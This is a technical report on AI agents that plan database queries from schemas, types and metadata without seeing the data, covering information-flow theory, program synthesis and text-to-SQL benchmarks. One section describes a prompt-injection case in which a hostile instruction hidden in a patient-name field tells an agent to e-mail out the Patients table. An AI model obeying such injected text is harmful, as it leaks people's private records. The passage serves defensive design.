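# AI agents that see schemas, types and metadata but not the data

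## What it means for an agent to see structure and not content

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The model chooses a step, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. Many agents query databases, open spreadsheets or search mailboxes, so at least some of the data goes back to the model too. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such agents, lists the places where sensitive information can leak long before any final answer: the queries an agent writes, the rows it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools, and the notes it stores for later.

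In this report, a model "sees" whatever is in the text it receives. In a content-blind agent, the model receives the user's request and a description of the data, but none of the data itself. The model writes a query or a program, and separate software runs it on the real records. Text-to-SQL systems, which turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard database query language, already keep most of the data from the model, because writing a query requires the names of the columns and only sometimes their contents.

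### The hospital database

One small database is enough to fix the vocabulary. It comes from Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSQL*, who use it to motivate a system that swaps sensitive names for symbols. It has three tables:

```
Patients(pid, name, hiv_status, diagnosis, treatment)
Hospital(hid, name, address)
Admissions(aid, pid, hid, date)
```

Each row of Admissions links one patient to one hospital on one date. A *value* is an item of data, such as the word "positive" in one patient's hiv_status cell. The *schema* describes the tables without their rows. It includes the tables' names, their columns, each column's type, and the fact that pid in Admissions refers to pid in Patients. Abedini and colleagues write the schema as a triple $(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \Phi)$ of tables, columns and constraints, and keep the stored values in a separate set $\mathcal{V}$.

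A *type* is a label for the kind of value that a column, variable or function accepts or returns. The date column has a date type. A mail tool might have the signature `send(to: address, body: text)`, which a model can use to call the tool without learning anything about anyone's mail. *Metadata*, the loosest of these terms, means data about data. It includes the schema, but also row counts, the earliest and latest admission dates, or the list of distinct entries in hiv_status. Some metadata follows from the schema alone, and some exists only because software has read the rows.

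### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor who knows no SQL asks how many patients the New York Hospital admitted with a positive HIV status. Software on the hospital's side puts the question and the schema into a prompt and sends it to the *planner*, the model that decides the steps or writes the program. The planner returns something like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.pid)
FROM Admissions a
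JOIN Patients p ON p.pid = a.pid
JOIN Hospital h ON h.hid = a.hid
WHERE h.name = 'New York Hospital'
  AND p.hiv_status = 'positive';
```

The DISTINCT is there because a patient admitted twice has two rows in Admissions. The planner could infer this from the schema, but it couldn't tell how the hospital records a positive test. If the column holds 1 and 0 instead of words (a mismatch that Abedini and colleagues mention), the query may run without error and count nobody, and nothing in the planner's input would show the mismatch.

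Next the *executor*, trusted software with access to the real tables, runs the query and gets a number, say 17. Up to this point, the only values that have left the hospital are the two that the doctor typed. The system's designers can send the 17 only to the doctor's screen, or they can return it to the planner, which can then phrase an answer, catch a mistake or choose another step.

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes this arrangement as a general pattern and calls the line between the model and the data the *inference boundary*. Its worked example is a 1.2-megabyte public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife. The model received a 4,018-byte description of the table and a question about which five species had caused the most damage. It wrote about a dozen lines of JavaScript, which ran over all the rows in the user's browser and ranked Canada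 geese first, with $15.4 million in damage over 190 strikes. Only the user, not the model, saw this result. The user can also keep the program and run it on next year's file without calling the model again.

The same arrangement works without a database. In another application, the planner writes programs that look up French companies in a public register and measure their roofs for solar panels. The planner has only the register's contract, which specifies the allowed queries and the format of the responses. The program makes hundreds of calls after the model has finished its part, whereas in ordinary tool use the model makes each call itself and each reply enters its input.

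The design has two limits. First, it doesn't cover tasks that require a model to read the text, such as summarising a doctor's notes or judging the tone of a letter. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a small local model for those fields. Second, the description of the data has to be produced by something that can read the data. In their implementations, a fixed piece of software does this. If a language model did it instead, the data would stay protected only if that model ran inside an environment the data's owner trusts.

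### An exact definition

Call everything the planner receives during a task its *view*: the prompt, the question, and any results, logs or error messages that come back. A planner is *content-blind* if any two databases with the same schema produce the same view. With $S(D)$ for the schema of a database $D$, and $\mathrm{View}(D,q)$ for the view when the user asks $q$, the condition is

$$S(D) = S(D') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{View}(D,q) = \mathrm{View}(D',q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

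We can test whether a planner sees only structure by replacing every patient in the hospital's data with an invented one, keeping the tables and columns, and asking the same question. If anything in the planner's input changes, the planner was seeing content too.

Computer security calls this property *noninterference*, a term Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) states it for two parties: $u$ does not interfere with $v$ if nothing $u$ does can influence the outputs $v$ later sees. For a content-blind agent, $u$ is the hidden data and $v$ is the planner. According to Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, the usual way to show that a program has the property is to compare two executions that differ only in their secret input and show that an attacker could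 observe no difference. They also stress that such a claim only makes sense relative to a model of what the attacker can observe. If an agent's software logs how long each query took and shows the log to the planner, then running time is part of what the planner can observe.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the planner may write different queries on two runs over the same database, and its earlier output is part of what it later receives. The equality must therefore hold between probability distributions, meaning that two databases with the same schema must give each possible view the same probability. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, work this out for a small programming language in which agents can prompt a model and run the code it returns. They give a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a slightly weaker version,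 in which a secret may affect whether a program finishes but nothing else. For two runs that differ only in their secrets, the statistical distance between the distributions of observable outputs is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

Suppose the hospital database $D$, which gave the answer 17, is identical to a second database $D'$ except that patient 412, who was in the New York Hospital last spring, is negative in $D$ and positive in $D'$. If the answer goes only to the doctor, the planner's view is the same for both databases. If the answer also goes back to the planner, its view contains 17 for $D$ and 18 for $D'$. The planner is then not content-blind, even though it received only one number and no names.

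Noninterference either holds or fails, so it doesn't measure how much information leaked. A count of 17 reveals almost nothing about patient 412 to an observer who knows nothing else, but it reveals that patient's status to an observer who already knows everyone else's. Differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record barely changes the probability of any output, does quantify the leak.

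Error messages need the same scrutiny as results. A misspelled column name produces the same error on every database with that schema, so returning the error reveals nothing about the rows. But an error that occurs while the query is running over the rows can depend on their contents. For example, a query can divide by zero exactly when patient 412 is positive, so the failure alone reveals the diagnosis. Each failure leaks only one bit, but Garby and colleagues point out that an unmonitored retry loop lets a program extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

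### Degrees of blindness

Few working systems match the strict definition exactly. Some hide more than it requires, and many hide less. The table sorts what a planner might receive by whether it passes the swapping test.

| What the planner receives | In the hospital database | Can it change when only the rows change? |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders for names | T1(C1, C2, C3, ...) | No |
| Real names and types | Patients(pid, name, hiv_status, ...) | No |
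| Statistics | earliest admission: 2 January 2019 | Yes |
| Sample values | hiv_status: positive, negative | Yes |
| Syntax errors | no column named "hivstatus" | No |
| Run-time errors and logs | division by zero | Yes |
| Query results | 17 | Yes |

The definition accepts both placeholders and real names because it treats the schema as public. But a table called Patients with a column called hiv_status reveals to an outsider that somebody keeps a register of people's HIV status, and Lahjouji and Colaco count table and column names as sensitive for this reason. Replacing the names with symbols hides this information, but the planner can then no longer use the names' meanings.

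Designs that let the planner see more than structure usually do so because it needs to know how values are written, such as how a hospital records "positive". The simplest fix is to give the planner examples. In *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), one agent explores the database files and writes the planner a compact summary that gives each column's type and a couple of sample values. Clinical systems differ on how much data to share. *MedFeat* (2026), which uses a model to invent new variables for predicting patient outcomes, sends feature names and types but holds back records and value distributions, while two earlier systems, CAAFE and FeatLLM, put sample patient rows in the prompt. The wildlife description in Pawlak and colleagues falls in between. It contains no rows, but its species names are real entries, and the top of its repair-cost range, $7,043,545, is the bill for one particular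 aircraft.

One can extend the definition to cover such cases by replacing $S(D)$ with a function $f(D)$ that returns the schema plus any statistics the owner has agreed to release, and requiring equal views whenever $f(D) = f(D')$. This is useful because the owner must write down which statistics are released. But all the protection now depends on the choice of $f$, and if $f$ returns the whole database, every planner satisfies the definition.

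Builders have a strong reason to return query results to the agent, because some tasks cannot proceed without them. Suppose each hospital keeps its staff list in a separate table, and the doctor wants the staff of whichever hospital had the most positive admissions. The agent cannot tell which staff table to query until it sees the result of a first query that identifies the hospital. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) reports that selecting tables once, in advance, fails in this situation, and that such cases account for the largest share of its system's shortfall in accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues take a cautious middle course. Their implementation automatically returns syntax errors to the model, with one retry by default, but returns run-time logs and samples of output only if the application explicitly passes them on.

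A product can offer this as a setting. *LLM Authorization*, a documentation page for the data-analysis assistant Louie, describes three options. NO_LLM sends nothing to a model. METADATA sends the question, the schema and earlier outputs, but not table values. DATA lets the model read the tables. According to the page, METADATA still allows some minor leakage, including special values that appear in queries.

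Those special values show a gap that no choice of schema can close. The doctor's question contained "New York Hospital" and "positive" before any software touched it. The definition holds the question fixed while the rows change, so a planner can satisfy it and still receive a patient's name because a user typed one or pasted in half a record to explain the problem. Pawlak and colleagues propose a check that adds little work because the trusted software already holds the data. The software can compare each prompt with the data and block any prompt that contains an excerpt.

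### Blind models and blind providers

Several companies now offer services that they say prevent the firm running the model from reading what customers send. Such a service has a blind provider, which is easy to confuse with a blind model.

Encryption is the purest way to get an agent that sees structure and not content. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the client encrypts its prompt and keeps the key. The server runs the ciphertext through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and returns a result only the client can read. With 128 tokens of input, around a hundred words, this took 366.4 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE*, by You, Yang and colleagues (2026), processed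 a prompt with 128 private tokens on a model of the same size in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. That is only the time to process the prompt, before the model writes an answer.

Secure hardware is much faster than cryptographic methods. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot see into. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead at under 7% for a small Llama model and near zero for a large one. *OTRO* (2026) rates such hardware the most practical option today because cryptographic methods are too slow for interactive use. Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that "not even Google" can access data in its sealed cloud, and Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* makes a similar promise about customers' prompts. Customers still have to trust the chip's maker and, according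 to the survey, the cloud company's protection against physical tampering.

In both sealed environments and encrypted inference, the model still uses the content of the data. According to a whitepaper by the security firm Irregular and Anthropic, the model works on unencrypted data inside the sealed environment. If the Patients table is in the prompt, the output depends on every row, and a model with a mail tool can send those rows in a message. Encrypted inference hides the numbers from the server, but the answer still changes when a diagnosis does. Both methods protect the data from the operator. A content-blind design protects any data it manages to withhold from both the operator and disclosure through the model's outputs.

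Redaction deletes the sensitive parts of a text and shows the model the rest, so the model still reads content. Deleting names and record numbers is not enough to protect a patient's identity, because ordinary details can identify someone in combination. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which trains a local medical agent to control what it tells remote models, treats the build-up of such details over several consultations as the main danger. On emergency-department records, it cut the share of cases in which an outsider could narrow the patient down to ten or fewer people from 74% to zero. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that removing a field can show that one value was absent from one run, but not that the value influenced nothing else the system did. No single log can establish noninterference, because that requires comparing runs with each other.

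Synthetic data gives the model false values in place of real ones. *Privacy-Preserving EHR Data Transformation via Geometric Operators* (2026) describes a hospital system that offers staff and language-model agents altered patient tables, with histograms and time series that should still resemble the real ones. A design like this passes the swapping test only if the software invents the fake rows from the schema alone, so that the view is the same whoever the real patients are. But realistic histograms require information about the real data, and rows computed from the real ones fail the test.

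### Secrets and hostile text

Besides keeping data secret, withholding values helps protect against prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or web page as if the user had written it. Suppose someone registers at the hospital and enters, in the name field, an instruction to e-mail the Patients table to an outside address. A planner that receives rows might follow that instruction. A planner that receives only the schema does not receive the contents of the name field, so the instruction cannot change its plan.

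In security theory, confidentiality and integrity are counterparts. Confidentiality stops information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity stops it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this observation to Kenneth Biba. Garby and colleagues build both into one system with two labels, "secret" and "untrusted", and a piece of data can carry either or both. A diagnosis from the hospital's own laboratory is secret, a public web page is untrusted, and the name that a stranger typed at registration is both.

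The barrier around a strictly content-blind planner both keeps data private and blocks injected instructions, but a designer who loosens it can weaken one protection without the other. Returning the count of 17 leaks something about the patients but gives an attacker no room to write an instruction. Returning a sample of names leaks more data and also gives an attacker that room. Moving the planner onto the hospital's own servers removes most of the worry about an outside provider, enough that Pawlak and colleagues justify their pattern by cost and repeatability instead, but an injected instruction works just as well on a local model. The dual-model design, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text without being able to call tools, protects the plan from hostile text but lets a model read as many secrets as the task needs.

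## Writing programs from types alone

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a description of what it should do. The description can be a logical formula, input-output pairs, an English sentence, or just a type. The hospital's planner had an English question and a schema, and a schema consists largely of types. For one class of programs, we can work out exactly how much the type determines about the program.

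### Functions that cannot inspect their data

The function `reverse` takes a list and returns it backwards. It works on lists of numbers, names or patient records. Its type is `[a] -> [a]`, where `a` stands for any type and the brackets mean "list of". Programmers call such a function polymorphic.

Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed that anyone who knows this type can state a theorem about the function without reading its code. If $f$ has type `[a] -> [a]`, then for every function $g$ and every list $xs$,

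$$\mathrm{map}\ g\ (f\ xs) = f\ (\mathrm{map}\ g\ xs),$$

where $\mathrm{map}\ g$ applies $g$ to each element. The reason is that $f$ receives no operations on the elements. It can reorder, drop or repeat them, but it can't test them, so it makes no difference whether we change the elements before or after $f$ moves them around. For example, take the function that drops the first element, and let $g$ add one. Starting from [1, 2, 3], both orders give [3, 4].

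A function that removes odd numbers breaks the law. If we remove the odd numbers from [1, 2, 3] and then add one, we get [3]. If we add one first, we get [2, 4]. The function has to test the list's elements, so it has the narrower type `[Int] -> [Int]` and doesn't contradict the theorem.

The proof rests on a theorem of John Reynolds and uses a property called parametricity. For any relation between two types, if two lists have the same length and their elements are related position by position, then $f$ must return two lists that are related in the same way. The map law is the special case in which the relation pairs each $x$ with $g(x)$. The swapping test for a content-blind planner has the same form, since it also compares two runs that differ only in the hidden values. If we treat the length of the list as public, parametricity directly gives noninterference for a function of type `[a]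 -> Int`. When the relation pairs every value of one type with every value of the other, any two lists of the same length are related, so the function must return the same number for both, which means it can count the patients but not how many are positive.

The guarantee depends on the programming language. Wadler proves it for a small language in which every program terminates, but the law needs an extra condition on $g$ if the language allows unrestricted recursion. The guarantee also fails if a program can check a value's type at run time. As Reasonably Polymorphic's *Theorems for Free Redux* explains, the free theorems exist because polymorphic functions can't branch on the type they are used at. Python and JavaScript allow such branching, so a polymorphic-looking signature in either language guarantees nothing by itself.

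### Counting the programs that fit a type

The law lets us count programs. We consider only total functions, which always finish and return a result, and treat two functions as the same if they give the same answer for every input.

Exactly one total function has type `a -> a`. To see this, take any value $x$ and let $g$ be the function that always returns $x$. The law for this type is $g(f(x)) = f(g(x))$. The left side is $x$ and the right side is $f(x)$, so $f$ returns its input.

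There are two functions of type `a -> a -> a`. Suppose $f$ returns True when run on True and False. For any other pair $x, y$, let $g$ send True to $x$ and False to $y$. Parametricity then gives $f(x, y) = g(f(\text{True}, \text{False})) = x$, so $f$ always returns its first input. If the run had returned False, $f$ would always return its second, so one run on made-up values is enough to identify the function.

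The same trick works for lists. Run $f$ on a list of three labels, [1, 2, 3], and the labels that come back describe what $f$ does to every list of three elements. If the output also has three elements, there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible behaviours, including [1, 1, 1] and [3, 2, 1]. Six of them use each label once and are therefore permutations. (If the output can have any length, there are infinitely many behaviours, and $f$ can behave differently for each length of input.)

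For comparison, here is how many functions there are when the elements are Booleans and the function may read them.

| Inputs and output | Polymorphic | Booleans only |
|---|---|---|
| One element to one element | 1 | 4 |
| Two elements to one element | 2 | 16 |
| Three-element list to three-element list | 27 | 16,777,216 |

The last figure is $8^8$ because there are eight lists of three Booleans, and the function can map each one to any of the eight.

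### A blind author can write a program that reads

The planner wrote the hospital query's condition `p.hiv_status = 'positive'` without seeing any patient's status. The query itself still tests that status when it runs, which a polymorphic program could not do. Hiding data from a program's author is therefore different from hiding it from the program.

An author, such as a content-blind planner, is blind if the text of the program it writes does not depend on the hidden values. A program $P$ is blind if it treats all values in a database $D$ alike, so that $P(\mathrm{map}\ g\ D) = \mathrm{map}\ g\ (P(D))$ for every $g$. Neither condition implies the other. A clerk who has read every patient's file can still write `reverse`, which is a blind program. A planner that has read none of the files can write a program that handles each diagnosis differently, which is not.

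Content-blind agents provide only the first property. Once the executor runs the planner's program, the program can read any value the executor lets it reach and, if it has a mail tool, send that value to anyone. It would be hard to do without this access to values, because most questions people ask of a database depend on what the rows contain. A fully polymorphic program could still count the rows of Patients or return the first ten.

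Some polymorphic functions can use limited information about their elements. Wadler discusses sorting functions of type `(a -> a -> Bool) -> [a] -> [a]`, where the first argument is a comparison that the caller supplies. That comparison is the function's only source of information about the elements, and the map law still holds for every $g$ that leaves the comparison's results unchanged. Adding an equality test that works on every type would break parametricity, so Haskell, a language with strict types, requires a polymorphic function's type to show when it compares elements for equality.

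In the hospital query, joining Admissions to Patients only requires checking whether patient numbers are equal. The hospital could therefore replace each number with a random token, using the same token in both tables, and the same rows would match. The test for "positive", however, needs the actual value. A cautious designer could write most of the query as polymorphic code and pass in the tests that read values as arguments. A reviewer would then have a short list of places where the program uses the actual data.

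### Richer types and the search for a program

Ordinary types do little to specify a task like sorting. Infinitely many functions have the type `[Int] -> [Int]`, and most of them are useless. A full specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. Of the 27 ways to fill three places from three distinct numbers, six are permutations, and one of those is in order.

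A refinement type attaches conditions like these to an ordinary type. Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama (2015), in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types*, built Synquid, a tool that takes a refinement type and returns a program that provably satisfies it. Their type for sorting is

```
sort :: xs: List a -> {IList a | elems v = elems xs}
```

Here `v` is the output, `IList` is a list in increasing order, and `elems` is the set of a list's elements. Since sets ignore repetition, this specification is slightly weaker than requiring a permutation of the input. A program that turned [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would satisfy it.

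Polymorphism can also specify part of a program's behavior implicitly. The function `replicate` should return a list of $n$ copies of $x$. Its refinement type requires only a list of $n$ elements of type `a`, but $x$ is the only available value of that type, so every element has to be $x$.

Synquid finds the program by building it piece by piece and type-checking each piece. For `replicate` it might first try the empty list, which has length 0 when the goal is length $n$. Instead of throwing this candidate away, it uses a logic solver to find the weakest condition under which the candidate would be correct. The solver returns $n \le 0$, which becomes the test of an `if`. In the other branch $n$ is positive, and Synquid tries calling `replicate` again. To guarantee that the program terminates, the new first argument must be at least 0 and less than $n$, so Synquid rejects $n$ and $n+1$ immediately,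 before it has built the rest of the branch. The result is

```
replicate n x = if n <= 0 then Nil
                else Cons x (replicate (dec n) x)
```

where `Nil` is the empty list, `Cons` adds an element to the front and `dec` subtracts one.

Synquid solved all 64 problems in its test set, 57 of them within five seconds. When it didn't reject bad pieces of a program early, 33 of the 64 problems timed out, and writing the code to insert a value into a binary search tree took over two minutes instead of under two seconds. But people had supplied much of the information in advance. For the harder algorithms, the user also has to provide types for helper functions, which Polikarpova and colleagues call the creative step, and some specifications were about as long as the resulting code.

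Programming by example requires less logic from the user but more data. The user supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and the tool searches for a program that fits them. For insertion into a binary search tree, an example-based tool called Myth needed 20 examples, each containing two whole trees, where Synquid needed one line. Examples work better for some other tasks, such as listing the nodes of a tree that match a condition, which Synquid's logic couldn't express. Many programs fit any finite set of examples, so somebody has to check the result by hand.

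Whether an agent stays content-blind depends on where its examples come from. If the doctor invents two patients to show what she wants, the planner sees the same thing whoever the real patients are. If software takes two rows from the table instead, the planner fails the swapping test because what it sees changes with the data.

### Searching a library by type

Most everyday programs chain together existing functions. *Program Synthesis by Type-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Guo, James and colleagues, 2019) presents a search tool for such programs, now known as Hoogle+. The programmer enters a type, without examples or refinements, and gets back a ranked list of Haskell programs.

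Suppose the programmer wants the first non-empty value in a list, or a default if there is none. The type is `a -> [Maybe a] -> a`, where `Maybe a` means a value that may be missing. Hoogle+ treats types as places on a map and library functions as roads between them, then looks for a route from the inputs to the output. The trouble is that polymorphic functions create infinitely many places, such as lists of lists of lists. Hoogle+ therefore starts with a very coarse map on which all types share one place. Its first route passes the whole list to a function that expects a single optional value, and the type checker rejects it. Hoogle+ uses that error to give lists a place of their own and searches again. The second route fails too, and the third gives a correct program:

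```
fromMaybe def (listToMaybe (catMaybes mbs))
```

It discards the missing values, takes the first of what remains, and falls back on the default.

With a library of 291 functions, the tool found a well-typed program for 43 of 44 queries, in a median time of 1.4 seconds. Finding the program someone wanted was harder. Guo and colleagues inspected the 179 programs it returned, at most five per query, and judged 66 of them (37%) interesting. When they stopped requiring programs to use all their inputs, the share fell to 13%. With all 291 functions available, the program above came 18th in the list.

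In one pair of queries, a more general type produced a better result, which is relevant to how to describe data to an author who cannot see it. The task was to look up a key in a list of key-value pairs. With the type `Eq a => [(a,b)] -> a -> b`, where the keys can be anything that supports equality, the intended program came first. With integer keys, the tool returned irrelevant programs, including one that used the key as a position in the list. Integers also support indexing and arithmetic, so many more wrong programs type-check.

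The hospital schema has the same weakness if it stores both patient numbers and hospital numbers as integers. A query that matches `Admissions.hid` with `Patients.pid` would type-check but return meaningless results. Giving each kind of identifier its own type would prevent this error without revealing any patient's number.

### Using an old program as the specification

Sometimes an earlier version of the program exists, and it is a much better specification than a type. When a company reorganises its database, for example, every query that used the old tables needs rewriting. Wang, Shah and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* with a tool called Migrator, which takes the old program, the old schema and the new schema as input.

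Migrator's worked example is a university database that keeps pictures of instructors and teaching assistants in two separate tables. The new schema moves all the pictures into a table of their own. Migrator first proposes matches between old and new columns, based mainly on their names, so that `IPic` and `TPic` both become `Pic`. It then writes a version of the program with eight gaps, each with a short list of possible fillings. These fillings can be combined to make 164,025 different programs.

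Trying them all one at a time would be slow, so Migrator uses each failure to rule out other candidates. For example, one candidate fails a short test that adds a teaching assistant and then looks that assistant up. The old program returns the assistant's name and picture, but the candidate returns nothing. Only two of the eight gaps affect those two operations, so Migrator can discard all 18,225 candidates that fill those two gaps in the same way. Migrator solved all 20 problems in the evaluation, some from real web applications, in an average of 69.4 seconds. The largest program had 263 functions.

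None of this requires a row from the real database. The failing test uses an invented assistant with a placeholder name and picture, which is enough because the tool only has to compare two programs. Instead of data, Migrator needs the old code, which already records what its users wanted.

### Language models with a type checker

A language model can make a good guess at what an English request means, which the older synthesizers could not, but it can still make type errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from six open models were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

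The method checks the program as the model writes it, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Before accepting each token, the checker works out whether the unfinished program could still become well-typed. If it couldn't, the model has to pick another token. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The checker searched for ways to convert the number to text, found `.toString()`, and blocked the model's original continuation.

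This cut compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, two standard sets of short programming exercises. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% when models wrote new code and 37% when they repaired code that didn't compile. When the smallest model wrote new code for HumanEval, the share of correct programs rose from 29.1% to 30.2%.

Even the small gain depends on how the experiment handled gaps in the checker, which covers only part of TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the checker only to regenerate the others. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checker to every program, and models did better without it in nearly every comparison. The strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the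 checker and 72.3% with it.

The cause was valid code that the checker couldn't handle. One model was about to call a function `isPalindrome` and define it further down, which TypeScript allows, but the checker rejected the name because it wasn't defined yet. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with the built-in `isNaN`, and the finished program was well-typed but wrong. Of the smallest model's programs, 4,231 compiled normally, and the checker would have rejected 982 of those.

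A complete checker, one that never rejects a program that could still become valid, doesn't have this problem. *ChopChop* (2025) proves that such a checker never lowers the chance of producing any particular valid solution. Biagiola and colleagues tested constraints on TOML, a simple configuration file format for which a complete checker is practical. Correctness improved by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

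Complete checkers for large languages are impractical to write from scratch, since Rust's compiler alone has over 600,000 lines. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) reuse the existing compiler. Their software fills the missing parts of a half-written Rust program with placeholders that fit any type, then compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can revise what it has already written. This also works with closed models, which the token-by-token method can't control. They tested seven models on two demanding tasks, translating C into Rust and using recently changed libraries. Compared with compiling only the finished file, their software reduced compilation errors and improved correctness in most combinations of model and task.

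All these methods remove programs that can't be right, but the model must still choose among the rest. In *TyFLow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a model asked to write a program that returns the first odd number in a list. Its first attempt used a variable that didn't exist. With a type checker in the loop, it wrote a different program that was well-typed but still wrong. They instead train a model to build each program together with a proof that its types are correct, and report that this eliminates type errors and increases the number of programs that pass their tests.

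### Two columns with the same type

Suppose the hospital replaces the single date in Admissions with two:

```
Admissions(aid, pid, hid, admitted, discharged)
```

A doctor asks how many patients the hospital had in March. One query counts March admissions, another counts March discharges, and a third counts patients who spent at least one night there that month. All three type-check. A patient who arrived on 30 March and left on 4 April appears in the first and third counts but not in the second.

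A better type checker wouldn't help, because the two columns have the same type. Swapping their names throughout any well-typed query over this table produces another well-typed query, so an agent can't choose between the two queries from types alone. The hospital could add a rule that nobody leaves before they arrive, which would distinguish the columns but still wouldn't show which one the doctor meant.

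Seeing the rows wouldn't settle it either. The planner can find out whether the hospital writes "positive" or 1 by looking at the column, but here it could read every admission in the table and still get three plausible numbers. The names "admitted" and "discharged" and the wording of the question help a language model guess, but if the wording is ambiguous, the planner has to ask the doctor.

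## How well language models work without seeing the values

A language model can infer a good deal from names like `admitted` and `discharged` that it can't infer from their shared type. The best evidence of how much comes from text-to-SQL, because researchers there have often run the same model with and without stored values in the prompt.

### Scoring a query

The usual measure is execution accuracy. A benchmark supplies a question, a database and a reference query that a person has checked. Software runs the model's query and the reference query on the database and compares the outputs. With $\hat{q}_i$ for the model's query on question $i$, $q_i$ for the reference query and $D_i$ for the database, the score over $N$ questions is

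$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{q}_i(D_i) = q_i(D_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, follow the official rules of BIRD, the main current benchmark, and compare outputs as unordered sets of rows.

The measure can pass wrong queries and fail acceptable ones. If the planner had left DISTINCT out of the hospital query, it would still score the point on any database where no patient has two admissions. In *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) read 100 queries that ran but failed a related automatic test, and judged 31% acceptable. Some of these had only returned an extra column, such as each conductor's years of work next to the name.

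The BIRD benchmark has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, which keep much of the messiness of real data. Researchers usually report results on its development set of 1,534 questions, so one percentage point is about 15 questions. Spider, an older benchmark, has cleaner databases and a development set of 1,034 questions.

BIRD also comes with written hints, which it calls evidence. Some of them contain values from the database, so results that rely on them may not show what a model can do from the schema alone. *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) gives examples. For a question about how many women opened accounts at a certain branch, the hint says that "female" means `gender = 'F'`. For another about accounts with weekly issuance, the hint supplies the Czech code in the table, `'POPLATEK TYDNE'`. Yun and Lee found that all but one of the top 30 systems on BIRD's leaderboard used the hints.

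### Adding a few rows to the prompt

The early experiments on Spider are the cleanest because it has no hints. Rajkumar and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Given only the question, it got 8.3% right, since it had to guess the table names. With the schema it got 59.9%, and with the schema and three rows from each table it got 67.0%, so the schema added about 52 points and the rows about seven. With ten rows per table instead of three, it got 63.3%.

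Seeing values can also cause errors. Asked for the city of the Alton airport, Codex searched for the airport code ALN instead of the name Alton. Rajkumar and colleagues attribute 14% of the errors they examined to shortcuts like this, in which the model relied on table values or on facts from its training.

*How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (Chang and Fosler-Lussier, 2023) repeated the comparison with a later version of Codex, which scored 73.1% from the schema alone and 75.7% with three values from each column. ChatGPT rose from 71.7% to 73.6%. The layout of the values mattered about as much as including them. When the prompt presented three rows per table as INSERT statements, the SQL command for adding data, Codex scored 71.9%, lower than with no values.

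Codex and ChatGPT were also tested with solved questions about the same database in the prompt. With 16 of these, Codex no longer gained from a list of the links between tables, presumably because it could copy the joins from the solved questions. Sample values still added 1.3 points for Codex and 1.9 for ChatGPT. This makes sense, since a solved question about France shows how "France" is written in the database but not how other countries are written.

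On BIRD, *BASE-SQL* (Sheng, Xu and Xie, 2025) reports that adding sample rows raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. But the baseline prompt in that experiment used a format called M-Schema, which already lists example values beside each column. The paper also reports a comparison that started from names and types, where adding three rows per table raised accuracy from 56.84% to 59.39%, a gain of 2.55 points. Both prompts included BIRD's hints.

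The gain varied a lot between models. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder gained only 0.26 points from the same rows, and DeepSeek-Coder lost 5.28 points when Sheng and colleagues added rows to M-Schema. After further training on questions about other databases, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 60.63% with no sample values in the prompt, which is higher than the untrained model scored with them. A hospital could get that improvement by training on public data, without exposing patient records, but the same training made the 7-billion-parameter version worse.

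Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose the values more selectively in *SIRIUS-SQL*. A model picked keywords from the question, and software found stored values with similar meanings and listed them next to the relevant columns. This raised accuracy from 69.82% to 71.45% for Qwen3-Coder and from 70.93% to 71.58% for the larger Qwen3-235B, where the gain amounted to about ten questions. Adding descriptions of the values and their ranges brought no reliable further gain. With everything included, Qwen3-235B scored 70.66%, slightly less than with the plain schema. Leaving out the ranges also helps privacy, because a range can expose a single record, as the top repair bill did in the wildlife table.

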